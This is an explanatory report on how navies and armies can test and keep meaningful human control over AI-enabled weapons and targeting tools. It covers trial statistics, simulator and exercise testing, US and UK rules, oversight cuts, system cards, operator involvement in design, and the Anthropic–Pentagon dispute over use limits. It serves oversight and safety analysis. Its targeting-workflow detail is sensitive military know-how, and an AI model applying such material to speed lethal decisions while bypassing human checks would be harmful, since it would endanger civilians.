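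The navy should write down the pass mark, the number of trials and the acceptable reasons for discarding a trial before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a team that has spent years developing a console may find an excuse to discard a bad result, for example by deciding that an operator who missed three helicopters was unwell.

### What to measure

| Measure | How testers record it | How it can mislead |
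|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | Share of wrong engagements in which the gun holds fire | An operator who stops everything scores 100% |
| Right actions blocked | Share of sound engagements that the operator stops | The share looks low if every real attacker is easy to recognise |
| Time to understand | Seconds from the alert until the operator correctly states what the gun will do and whether it should | Saying the answer aloud takes time too |
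| Situation awareness | Share of correct answers when testers pause the simulation | Operators learn what testers ask about and memorise it |
| Workload | Operators' own ratings, heart rate, or speed at a small extra task | Operators may report a light load while making more mistakes |

The first two measures should decide whether the console passes, and the other three help explain a failure. If operators miss wrong engagements and need 14 seconds of a 15-second countdown to understand them, the countdown is probably too short. If they answer wrongly within 5 seconds, the display or the training is more likely to be the cause.

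To measure situation awareness, testers stop the simulation at random moments, blank the screen and ask a few questions. They might ask where the helicopter is, whether track 14 has answered the transponder signal, and which track the gun will engage next. The answers can distinguish between operators with the same score. Two people may each stop 57 of 60 wrong engagements, one because they understand each case and the other because they press stop whenever anything comes near the helicopter. The second operator would do badly when a fishing boat is in danger instead. The pauses interrupt the task, so testers should leave the first few proposals after each pause out of their timing data.

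The table does not include the software's own accuracy. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. There doesn't yet seem to be an agreed set of measures for human control. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, the summary of a symposium with 180 participants from 28 countries, recommends developing "robust evaluation metrics" for it.

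### How many trials a pass needs

If operators face 60 wrong engagements in a test and stop every one, the result rules out miss rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. With a true miss rate of 5%, the chance of stopping all 60 would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The result is still compatible with a miss rate of 4%, at which about one such test in twelve would produce no misses.

A handy approximation is that a test without misses rules out rates above 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out a miss rate of 1%, the navy needs about 300 trials without a miss. It can also allow a few misses in a longer test:

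| Misses allowed | Trials to rule out a 5% miss rate | Trials to rule out a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

A good console is more likely to pass the longer tests. If operators really miss 1% of wrong engagements, they have a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. They have a 93% chance of passing a test with 153 trials and three misses allowed, although both tests are equally strict about the 5% limit.

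The navy also has to limit how many times the maker can take the test. A console with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-trial test by luck. If the maker can take the test ten times, making changes in between that don't affect the miss rate, the chance of at least one pass rises to 39%.

All these figures assume the trials are independent, and ten trials with the same operator are not. Suppose one operator in ten has misunderstood the transponder symbol and misses every wrong engagement that depends on it, while everyone else catches them all. The true miss rate for those engagements is 10%. If six operators face ten such engagements each, there is a 53% chance that none has the misunderstanding and the test records 60 stops out of 60. If 60 operators face one each, that chance is 0.2%.

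Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials per operator, and ρ (rho) measures how much one person's results resemble each other, from 0 if they are no more alike than different people's results to 1 if they are identical. With ten trials per operator and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Sixty trials then provide only about as much information as 21 independent ones, and a test with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 13%. Testers need to estimate ρ from earlier trials, because a test with no misses gives no information about how operators differ.

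Adding operators helps more than adding trials per operator. With the same ρ, matching 300 independent trials would take 108 operators with five wrong engagements each, or 72 operators with 20 each. With 60 operators or fewer, no number of trials per operator would be enough. A small navy may have too few people trained on the gun to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, but it could still test for a rate below 5% with 22 operators and five wrong engagements each.

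Test scenarios need variety. If 60 operators all see a helicopter approach from the same direction in clear weather, the test shows only how they respond under those conditions.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Testing operators with a realistic error rate takes a long time. If the software is wrong once in 100 proposals and two proposals arrive a minute, operators have to spend 250 hours at the console to see 300 wrong proposals. If it is wrong once in 1,000, they need 2,500 hours. A test team short of time could make every fifth proposal wrong and finish in 12.5 hours.

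People miss rare targets more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in visual searches such as screening luggage X-rays. Someone who hardly ever finds a target tends to give up each search sooner and to want more evidence before reporting one. Automation bias probably also makes people miss more targets.

A test in which many of the AI's proposals are wrong makes a console look better than it is, because operators miss a larger share of wrong proposals when such proposals are rare. In an invented example, operators might miss 5% of wrong proposals when one in five is wrong, but 25% when one in 1,000 is. A navy that relied on the test would then expect 5 wrong attacks for every 100 wrong proposals and get 25.

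The best remedy is to make the test resemble a normal watch. At two proposals a minute, an operator sees 480 in four hours, and about five will be wrong if the software makes one error in every 100 proposals. The 108 operators in the earlier calculation could therefore each stand one four-hour watch, a total of 432 hours. That is a lot of operator time, but not an absurd amount for a weapon that many ships will carry.

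If the software errs much less often, testers can give separate groups different error rates, such as one in 5, one in 25 and one in 100, and see how the miss rate changes. If the miss rate is still rising at the lowest error rate, operators at sea will probably do worse than any of the groups. The navy should then require the group with the rarest errors to pass by a margin, instead of averaging the groups.

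### From a desk to a firing range

Testing should start long before there is a working gun. A designer can show five operators a desk prototype, such as a few screens on a laptop, and ask them what the gun is about to do. If a symbol misleads 30% of people, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will misread it, but if it misleads only 5%, the chance falls to 23%. A desk session cannot show whether operators will react in time, because no countdown is running and they have no other tasks.

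A simulator adds the countdown, the other tracks and a full watch. It is the only practical place to collect data on hundreds of wrong engagements, since testers can repeat a scenario exactly and nobody gets hurt if an operator misses one. The results depend on how well the simulator imitates the real system. If the simulated radar never loses a track behind a squall, operators in the test will never have to deal with one that returns under a new number. The Pentagon's manual therefore requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system's performance and surroundings.

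In an exercise, the crew uses the real console on a moving ship with real radios, while the gun is disabled and testers feed in some false tracks. This can reveal problems that no simulator includes, such as an officer who keeps calling the operator away from the screen. But an exercise produces few wrong engagements. If testers insert 20 and operators stop them all, the result rules out only miss rates above about 14%, even if every trial is independent. Britain may soon have more chances to collect such data. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) promises to include AI in all major exercises and to record the lessons systematically.

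A live trial shows whether the stop command reaches the gun and stops it firing. The target has to be an uncrewed drone standing in for the helicopter, safety officers watch every shot, and the crew knows it is on a range. Perhaps a dozen firings give little evidence of how often people miss errors. CNAS argues that the Pentagon could test more efficiently if its test safety rules reflected the fact that uncrewed systems endanger people differently from crewed ones when they fail.

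Testers can combine the results by repeating some scenarios at more than one step. Suppose operators take 8 seconds to press stop in the simulator and 10 seconds in the same scenarios during an exercise. The test team should then add at least 2 seconds to its other simulator times, plus the delay it measured on the range between the stop command and the gun's response, and compare the totals with the countdown.

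### Observation, stress and software updates

Sailors who expect a test will probably look harder for errors, so the measured miss rate is more likely to be too low than too high. Testers can reduce this effect by spreading the trials over weeks of ordinary training, recording them automatically and not announcing which watches contain tests. They can then check whether performance declines as the novelty wears off. They can't keep the trials completely secret, because *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the British military's main directive on AI, requires tests with human participants to follow the Ministry of Defence's research ethics rules. Sailors could instead agree in advance to a month in which any watch may contain a test.

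No test can reproduce the fear of being killed, so a console that passes its tests may still fail in combat. Testers can add noise, fatigue, simultaneous alarms and a failing radio, and measure how quickly performance gets worse as they add more. A console that fails under moderate stress is clearly unfit for combat. Suppose 95% of operators finish the task within 8 seconds when rested, 10 amid noise and radio failures, and 13 after a night without sleep. A 15-second countdown would pass all these tests, but the trend gives little confidence that it would be long enough in combat. The navy could then lengthen the countdown or reduce what the operator has to check.

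The hardest objection to answer is that a software update can invalidate a test result even when it improves the software. Suppose the software makes one wrong proposal in 100, and operators miss 20% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and 20 get through. An update cuts the error rate to one in 1,000, but operators now see so few errors that they miss 40% of them. Only 4 of the 10 wrong proposals get through, so the ship is safer, but operators now stop 60% of errors instead of 80%. Anyone who relies on the 80% figure, for instance to justify using the gun near an airport, needs a new test.

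Testers can record the exact software version with every result and rerun the automated tests after each change. They should also decide beforehand which changes require a new test with people, such as a new symbol, a different countdown or a large change in the error rate. The Department of Defense requires test plans to include monitoring for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. Later evaluations, once the system is in service, can use the same criteria for retesting.

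### American and British rules

The American manual has good requirements for testing how people use a system. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions in which it is supposed to perform well. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent an unintended result, which is very close to the claim about the ship's gun. The overall test plan must include simulation of rare and dangerous conditions and a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming.

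The manual leaves each programme to set the minimum number of operators, the rate of wrong proposals and the pass mark, so a team could meet its wording with six operators and a questionnaire. The manual's definition of workload also seems muddled. Its list of measures for human-machine integration describes workload as how much work the system can handle, but another passage calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

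A bigger gap is that the manual, as issued in December 2024, doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The Pentagon planned to add them once test methods had matured. The manual wouldn't have covered the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that engineers run while a system is in development.

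The British directive has a wider scope, which includes large language models and reinforcement learning. The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a model reached a particular decision, but argues that people can still judge the risk from how the system performs overall. In place of such explanations, the directive relies on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. This is reasonable only if the tests include the operator, because the safety of people near the gun depends on what the operator and the software do together.

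Project teams must define performance targets for the conditions of use and show that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. A tester could therefore demand 300 trials for a gun and accept 60 for software that sorts photographs, though the directive contains no such figures. Where AI replaces or supports an existing method, teams must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system performs at least as well overall. Teams must also state how people are involved in every agreed context of use and re-examine this when the context changes. A navy that tested its gun in the open ocean would have to re-examine human involvement before using the gun in a strait full of fishing boats.

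In their June 2026 letter, the defence leaders also promise to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task" with the AI Security Institute, a government body. Faster model checks would help after updates, but they can't replace the 432 hours of watches, because a model's score doesn't show whether a tired operator will notice its mistakes.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

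The American manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks the armed services' testing and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. According to CBS News, by law no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests.

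On May 27, 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year, from a budget that CBS News put at about $377 million.

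The order left 30 civilian posts. Sources differ on how many there were before it. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists 89. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) on behalf of members of Congress gives 126, citing the same audit. By January 2026, the number in GAO's table had risen to 45, but unevenly across teams. The team that assesses cyber threats had 9 of its 10 posts back, while the land warfare team had 5 of 19.

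The number of weapon programmes that the Pentagon's testing-oversight office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The staff described a risk, not a weapon that had failed, and they have an interest in getting colleagues back. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

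The services still run their own tests, so they can still test a stop button despite the cuts. But a service that wants its new gun quickly has a reason to settle for 60 trials, and fewer outsiders are now available to insist on 300. The gap in outside oversight is probably widest in the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. According to the congressional letter, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. Some of the office's staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

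Congress has since required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and by June 2026 the office was analysing its workload and staffing. The public has also lost a way to check on the office, because all of its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, according to Senator Warren's office.

### System cards

Test results also have to reach the people who buy and use a system. CETaS, a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, includes an eight-page template for a system card in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024). The card records an AI system's properties and the evidence for them, covering legal matters, the supply chain, performance and security. In an accompanying policy brief, CETaS (2024) explains that national security bodies need the card because they have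 less direct oversight of design and development when outside companies do the work.

The institute wrote its card for national security bodies in general, and the British military now has its own templates. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook from the Ministry of Defence's AI centre that includes model cards and system cards. A model card gives the purpose, performance and limits of one trained model, while a system card describes the whole system in its setting, so results about operators fit best in the system card.

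A card's reliability depends on the checks behind it, and a buyer without its own testers may have to rely on the supplier's claims. Outside specialists could help, but Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) find in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that various factors limit both the supply of and demand for such services.

For the ship's gun, a card that gave only the software's accuracy would tell a captain nothing about the operator's chance of stopping it. A more useful entry might read:

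In the test, 22 sailors each stood one four-hour simulator watch with software version 3.2, and about one in 100 of the proposed engagements was wrong. The sailors missed 2 of the 110 wrong engagements and blocked 310 of the 10,450 sound ones. The test did not cover fishing boats behind the target, more than six tracks at once, or operators more than three months after training.

With that entry, a captain about to enter a crowded strait would know that nobody had tested the gun there, and could switch it to approval control or keep it off.

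## How developers and operators work together

The captain learned from the system card that nobody had tested the gun with fishing boats behind the target. Any sailor could have told the designers years earlier that the ship often works among fishing boats. Methods such as STPA depend on that kind of knowledge, and developers can get it from operators in several ways.

### Interviews and observation

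Operators often can't list what they need from a console, because much of their skill is habit. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out this knowledge. In the critical decision method, one of the best known, an interviewer asks about one hard decision the person actually made. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders decide.

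Suppose an air-defence officer once nearly fired on a friendly helicopter. The officer first tells an interviewer the whole story. Together they draw up a timeline and mark each point where the officer's view of the situation changed. The interviewer then goes back over those points, asking what the officer saw, what they expected to happen next, and what a newcomer would have missed. The officer might say they held fire because the aircraft slowed down, as helicopters do when they approach a ship's deck. The designers might then require the console to show how a track's speed has changed over the last minute, as well as its current speed.

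The method's main weakness is that it relies on memory. People who know how an incident ended tend to remember the decisive clue as clearer than it was, so designers should check the clue against recordings and test whether showing it helps.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, published its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* in 2018 to help engineers turn interviews into requirements. The guide groups questions and sample requirements under themes, including the three from interdependence analysis (observing, predicting and directing the machine). On the ship, an interviewer asking about directing the machine might ask when the officer last wanted to correct the tracking software and couldn't. If the officer remembers relabelling the same ferry six times in one watch, the designers can add a requirement that the software keep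 corrections.

A list of themes makes it harder to overlook a whole topic, but an officer who has only used a radar screen may have little to say about software that proposes targets.

Observation is better than interviews for learning about routine work, because it reveals things people wouldn't think to mention. A developer who sits behind a crew might see an operator write the helicopter's return time on a sticky note, or turn down an alarm that sounds too often. Interviews are better for learning about rare emergencies, which an observer can easily miss. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one shift out of ten, a developer who watches a single shift has a 90% chance of not seeing it.

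### Prototypes, placements and exercises

In joint prototyping, developers show operators a rough version, change it, and show it to them again, so they can reject bad ideas quickly. In the Dutch virtual-reality trial, developers added a limit on how much the robots communicated after comments from only eight soldiers.

Operators who have spent weeks helping to design a console know its quirks and want it to succeed, so they make poor test subjects. In one study of a hundred-robot swarm, both commanders had helped to develop the system, which may partly explain their low workload. A programme should keep some operators away from its prototypes until the formal tests.

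Developers can also work inside a unit. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did this with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that highlights possible targets in images and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes company engineers who worked beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad. They taught soldiers to use the system and noted which features the soldiers found useful or frustrating. The engineers believed that working this closely let them improve the system faster. One drawback is that the person who hears a complaint works for the company selling the software, so the unit should keep its own list of complaints and remove one only when the soldier who raised it agrees.

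Exercises show how the software, the radios and the commander's habits fail in combination. The corps timed its 90-day development cycles to match its exercises, so developers soon found out whether a change had worked. The exercises began with basic simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets.

### From a complaint about the weather to a new test

During this work, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. Although it still worked, they told the developers, who improved it for a range of weather conditions. Probasco doesn't publish the requirement, the test or the size of the improvement. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a complaint might lead to a test.

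A soldier complains that the software misses trucks when it snows. The developers go through old images and find that it detects 90 of 100 vehicles in clear weather but only 60 of 100 in snow. The team writes a requirement that the software detect at least 85% of vehicles in snow, with no more false detections than in clear weather. The developers then add snowy images to the training data.

Testers try the new version on 200 vehicles in snowy images that the developers have never seen. If it detects 180 of them, the team can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 85%, provided the images are independent. The testers also repeat the clear-weather test, because retraining can make software worse at something it used to do well.

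The same complaint should lead to a second, more easily overlooked requirement that the screen warn operators when the weather is outside the tested range. Operators in the corps sometimes switched algorithms off when they noticed a loss of accuracy, but a new crew might not notice. Testers should count how many operators search the image themselves after seeing the warning. The warning and the off switch give operators some control over the mistakes that remain after the algorithm is improved.

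### What the AutoPractices experts recommended

The AutoPractices project collected advice on involving users throughout a system's life. The team surveyed experts online with open questions, interviewed some of them individually, and grouped the answers into eight themes. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025) presents the results as a map of practices. After two workshops and further comments, the team turned the map into the 2026 toolkit, which contains 54 sets of practices. In all, 49 people took part, including current and former military personnel, lawyers, engineers and academics.

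The map calls for constant involvement of operators and commanders in design, even after a system enters service. In the toolkit, the AutoPractices Project recommends involving users at several stages:

- **Interface design:** Users help developers work out how much human intervention a mission needs.
- **Procurement:** Users give officials the same advice before they buy, including how much of the mental work to leave to the software.
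- **Testing:** Users try the interface, and testers check whether they understand it and can still make lawful decisions with it. Lawyers and ethicists take part too.

In the map's most specific proposal, one participant wanted contracts to let users demand changes at no extra cost if "concept drift reduces meaningful human control". Concept drift occurs when changes in the world make a model's training out of date, for example when an enemy starts to disguise its trucks. A supplier would reasonably object to unlimited free work, and the two sides could disagree about what "meaningful" means. A navy could avoid both problems by tying the clause to a test, such as whether operators still stop 95% of wrong engagements.

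All of this is expert opinion, and the project didn't compare systems built with and without users' involvement. The toolkit also marks which parts of agency each practice supports, but these marks are judgments too, and some look doubtful. For example, it marks involving users in interface design as helping people decide and act, but not as helping them understand the system, although users seem well placed to spot a misleading symbol.

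The team didn't publish how many participants came from each profession, because its categories might not match how participants saw themselves. Readers therefore can't tell how many had operated a military AI system. The recommendations are sensible enough to try, but a buyer can't estimate from them how many errors user involvement would prevent.

The project also acknowledges that many armed forces buy AI products off the shelf, after the supplier has made most of the design choices. Users can still influence which product the buyer chooses and how testers examine it, but by then changing the interface may be expensive.

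### Integrators

Even when developers and operators meet, they may misunderstand each other. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) examines integrators, the people who work between the two groups and fit a system into an existing organisation. They may be project managers, lawyers, systems engineers or specialists in human factors. On the ship, an integrator would explain to developers what the rules of engagement mean by "hostile", and to officers why a "95% accurate" label may be wrong most of the time.

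Müller and colleagues want integrators involved before anyone builds a model, so that users don't expect more than the system can do and developers know where it will operate. Their article is about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but many of their concerns also apply to weapons.

Müller and colleagues give the example of the Signal group chat in which senior US officials discussed an impending attack in Yemen. The encryption worked, but an official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact, so a journalist was added to the group. Müller and colleagues have no doubt that well-trained integrators would have caught the problem beforehand. But that is easier to say in hindsight, and the officials might have ignored the integrators.

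Müller and colleagues recognise that integrators may keep quiet about a fault, since they may be outside consultants and the users who can dismiss them may be generals or ministers. An armed force could reduce this risk by letting integrators report problems to an independent test team. The article also sets out ten "pillars" of responsible integration, including documentation, feedback and emergency plans, but it illustrates them with a hypothetical system and offers no measured results.

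Maven had more than one kind of integrator. A contractor, ECS Federal, used feedback from soldiers to find software companies, bring them into the project and sometimes remove them. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work in the corps, constantly put operators in touch with companies and taught each side how to work with the other. Probasco calls such leaders "trilingual" because they understand operations, technology and contracting. But a project that relies on one such officer is fragile, because officers regularly move to new posts.

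### Four cases

The cases below differ in what users changed, and even more in what anyone measured.

| Case | What users changed | What the project measured |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy research after the *Vincennes* | The information on an air-defence display | Officers' judgments and actions in a simulator |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | The moment at which the system takes over | Unwanted activations and crashes prevented |
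| 18th Airborne Corps and Maven | Algorithms, workflow and the system's purpose | Staff numbers and speed |
| US Air Force experiments at Nellis | Tools for choosing weapons and making plans | Speed, number of options and share of usable plans |

The crew of the *Vincennes* believed the Iranian airliner they shot down was descending towards the ship, but the ship's data showed the airliner climbing. The consoles showed altitude only as a number, so officers had to compare readings over time to see whether a plane was climbing or descending, which is difficult during a fight.

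The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Researchers interviewed officers about real incidents and found that the officers rarely compared possible responses. Their main difficulty was working out what a contact was and what it intended. The programme's prototype display therefore showed the history of a contact's altitude and range, and listed the evidence for and against different explanations of what it was.

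In simulated scenarios, experienced officers using the display were better at picking out the most important contacts and took more of the defensive steps the situation called for. These measures are close to what a buyer of a control feature needs to know. But few command teams took part, and the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the interviews and how much from the designers' skill.

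The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System reverses the usual arrangement by intervening when the pilot fails to act. It compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map. If the jet is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has fainted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control. The pilot can override it.

The hardest decision was when the system should act. A jet diving at 45 degrees at 250 m/s loses about 177 m of height every second, so a system that acts too late cannot save it. One that acts too early would interrupt ordinary low flying, and pilots would switch it off. Test pilots flew toward terrain and judged when an automatic recovery felt like interference. Engineers used those judgments to delay the recovery until the last moments, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

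The Air Force began installing the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This evidence is unusually good because flight data can show that a jet was seconds from hitting the ground, whereas an armed force may never find out that an operator approved a strike on the wrong building.

In Maven's best-known result, reported by Probasco, the corps matched the performance of a famous US targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people, compared with the cell's more than 2,000. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the first test, in August 2020, "did not go especially well", and one soldier said bluntly that the technology didn't work. Users and their commanders later helped turn a project meant for intelligence analysis into a tool for artillery. C4ISRNET quotes an officer saying that the corps can now pass on a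 target in under a minute.

General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the work began, judged progress by how efficiently the corps could handle targets, not by software milestones. This left developers free to change direction, but it also gave them more reason to speed up the process than to help people find mistakes. The staffing figures don't show how many wrong targets either team approved. Satellites, data links and much else had changed in 19 years, so the difference isn't due to the software alone.

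Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If three of them had to review every target, each would have 24 seconds per target, close to the 20 seconds that a source described for Lavender.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of automation bias and of people cross-checking less because they assume the system has already done it. These risks now affect far more people than those in one corps. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, every US combatant command had licences by early 2026, and the Pentagon has since decided to make Maven a formal programme of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

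### The experiments at Nellis

In 2025, an Air Force battle lab at Nellis, near Las Vegas, ran several experiments that brought developers and operators together. In the July experiment, seven teams built tools for choosing a weapon to attack a target. The developers first watched crews do the job without AI, then built and revised their tools over two weeks. At the end, crews with the tools competed against crews without them.

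The Department of War's release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and had accuracy "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds and the operators produced three in 16 minutes, a much smaller difference in the number of options than the release reported. Some of the software's plans also weren't viable. One that he described used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

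More options also take operators longer to check. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each solution would need 100 minutes to review those for a single problem. A shorter list of clearly different options would probably be more useful.

The next experiment tested planning whole sequences of actions. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. This compares the best tool with typical human performance. Henley doesn't say who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which came from software. A fairer comparison would include all the tools and the plans that people finally chose when using them, since a commander would carry out the chosen plans.

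The experiment also couldn't show whether developers had fixed the problem with cloud, because the simulation didn't fully include weather. Organisers instead introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. One sceptical operator came to trust the tools after seeing that some of their plans were "about 80% solutions". That might be a sensible response to a useful tool, but greater trust is good only if operators still find the faulty 20%.

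Another experiment at Nellis, in June 2025, came closer to measuring this. Targeting teams worked with an application built on Maven, and observers compared its recommendations with experienced people's own assessments. According to Defense News' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025), the Air Force used the more accurate human information to refine the algorithms. If testers recorded each disagreement and later established whether the person or the software was right, they could calculate how often people corrected the software and how often they overruled good advice. The published accounts don't include these figures.

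### When operators want the wrong thing

Users sometimes prefer a design that performs worse. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, who studied displays for the US Navy, found that people liked realistic three-dimensional pictures of ships and aircraft, although they identified plain symbols more accurately. Müller and colleagues cite a related case from 2003, in which military users of a planning system kept asking for one simple way to enter their statements and avoided the richer method the developers had built. Those users may have been right, because a method that people avoid is not useful. Developers should test users' preferences, which they can do by building both versions and counting the mistakes people make with each.

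Operators may also ask for faster systems with fewer checks, especially if their commanders reward speed. A crew annoyed by a confirmation step will notice the two seconds it takes every time, but may never see the one wrong attack it prevents. When operators ask developers to remove a check, the team should first measure how many wrong actions get through without it. Developers under pressure also give up checks for speed. Claude said that a two-week sprint left too little time to build in "checks and balances".

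The people a weapon might hit don't take part in the workshop, and operators can't be expected to speak for them. Lawyers can join the design team, as the AutoPractices experts recommend, but they may not know how families behave near a checkpoint or where people shelter during an attack. Developers could ask aid workers and people who have lived through such attacks. They could also build test scenarios from investigations of past civilian deaths, and forbid the team to drop them just because operators find them unrealistic.

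Secrecy can keep developers away from the people and data they most need. Maven's managers used a secure unclassified network to bring in new companies quickly. The Nellis experiments took place at an unclassified site, which made it easier for companies and allies to join, but an unclassified scenario may leave out the details that make a real decision hard.

Cost also limits contact between developers and operators. Some companies worked on Maven before they had a signed contract, and others accepted a loss. A small company with a better idea might not be able to afford either. If an armed force wants developers to spend months with its units, it should pay for that time in the contract.

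### Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on use

Developers and users may also disagree about what a system is for. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over the company's refusal to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* describes the Pentagon as wanting the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but Pentagon officials denied any interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out and said that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

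The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products and military contractors to stop doing business with it. On August 27, a federal judge in California found that this was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The judge blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

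In a separate, narrower case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic in September, with one judge dissenting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the company was considering its options. Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, and they don't settle who should set limits on military AI.

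The Pentagon has a strong argument about accountability. Voters can remove a government, and commanders answer for unlawful attacks, but Anthropic is not elected. A company also can't foresee every mission, and a commander who depends on its software could face problems if the company objected during a war. The AutoPractices toolkit supports part of this argument by advising buyers not to let suppliers' priorities replace their own and to avoid depending on a single company.

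Anthropic's best argument is that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its judgment carries weight because a developer is often the first to learn how its model fails. The phrase "all lawful purposes" also leaves a great deal open, since US policy doesn't require a human in the loop. Anthropic's side has support from the same toolkit, which has buyers identify unsuitable uses of AI before development begins.

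Evidence could settle part of the disagreement. If Anthropic says a model is too unreliable to select targets, an independent team can test the model against an agreed error rate. No test can show how much surveillance a democracy should accept, so that decision belongs with legislators. A supplier's refusal gives the public little protection, because the Pentagon can buy a model from a company with looser terms.

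Punishing a supplier for a public disagreement could make operators less safe. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals court's decision may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If that caution spreads to reports of faults, operators may not hear about a weakness that the developer knows about. A contract could protect operators by requiring suppliers to disclose known failures and forbidding the buyer to penalise suppliers for doing so. It could also require whichever side ends the contract to give enough notice for crews to train on a replacement.

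## Learning from use after the system is fielded

A supplier can disclose only the failures it knows about, and some appear only after crews have used a system for months. Suppose the software on the invented ship recommends engaging track 31, which it labels a hostile drone. The operator looks at the camera image, doubts the label and presses stop. The next day, the coastguard confirms that the drone belonged to it. Nobody was hurt, so the crew may forget the incident, and a month later another ship could shoot down the same kind of drone.

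To learn from it, the navy needs a record:

| Item | Entry for track 31 | What reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Version 3.2 labels the track a hostile drone | Whether this version keeps making the same mistake |
| Evidence shown | Radar supports the label, no transponder reply, blurred camera image | Whether the operator had a reason to doubt the label |
| Time taken | Camera opened after 5 seconds, stop pressed after 11 | How close the operator came to the end of the countdown |
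| Response | Stop, and the gun held fire | Whether the command worked |
| Outcome | Coastguard drone, confirmed the next day | Whether the operator was right |

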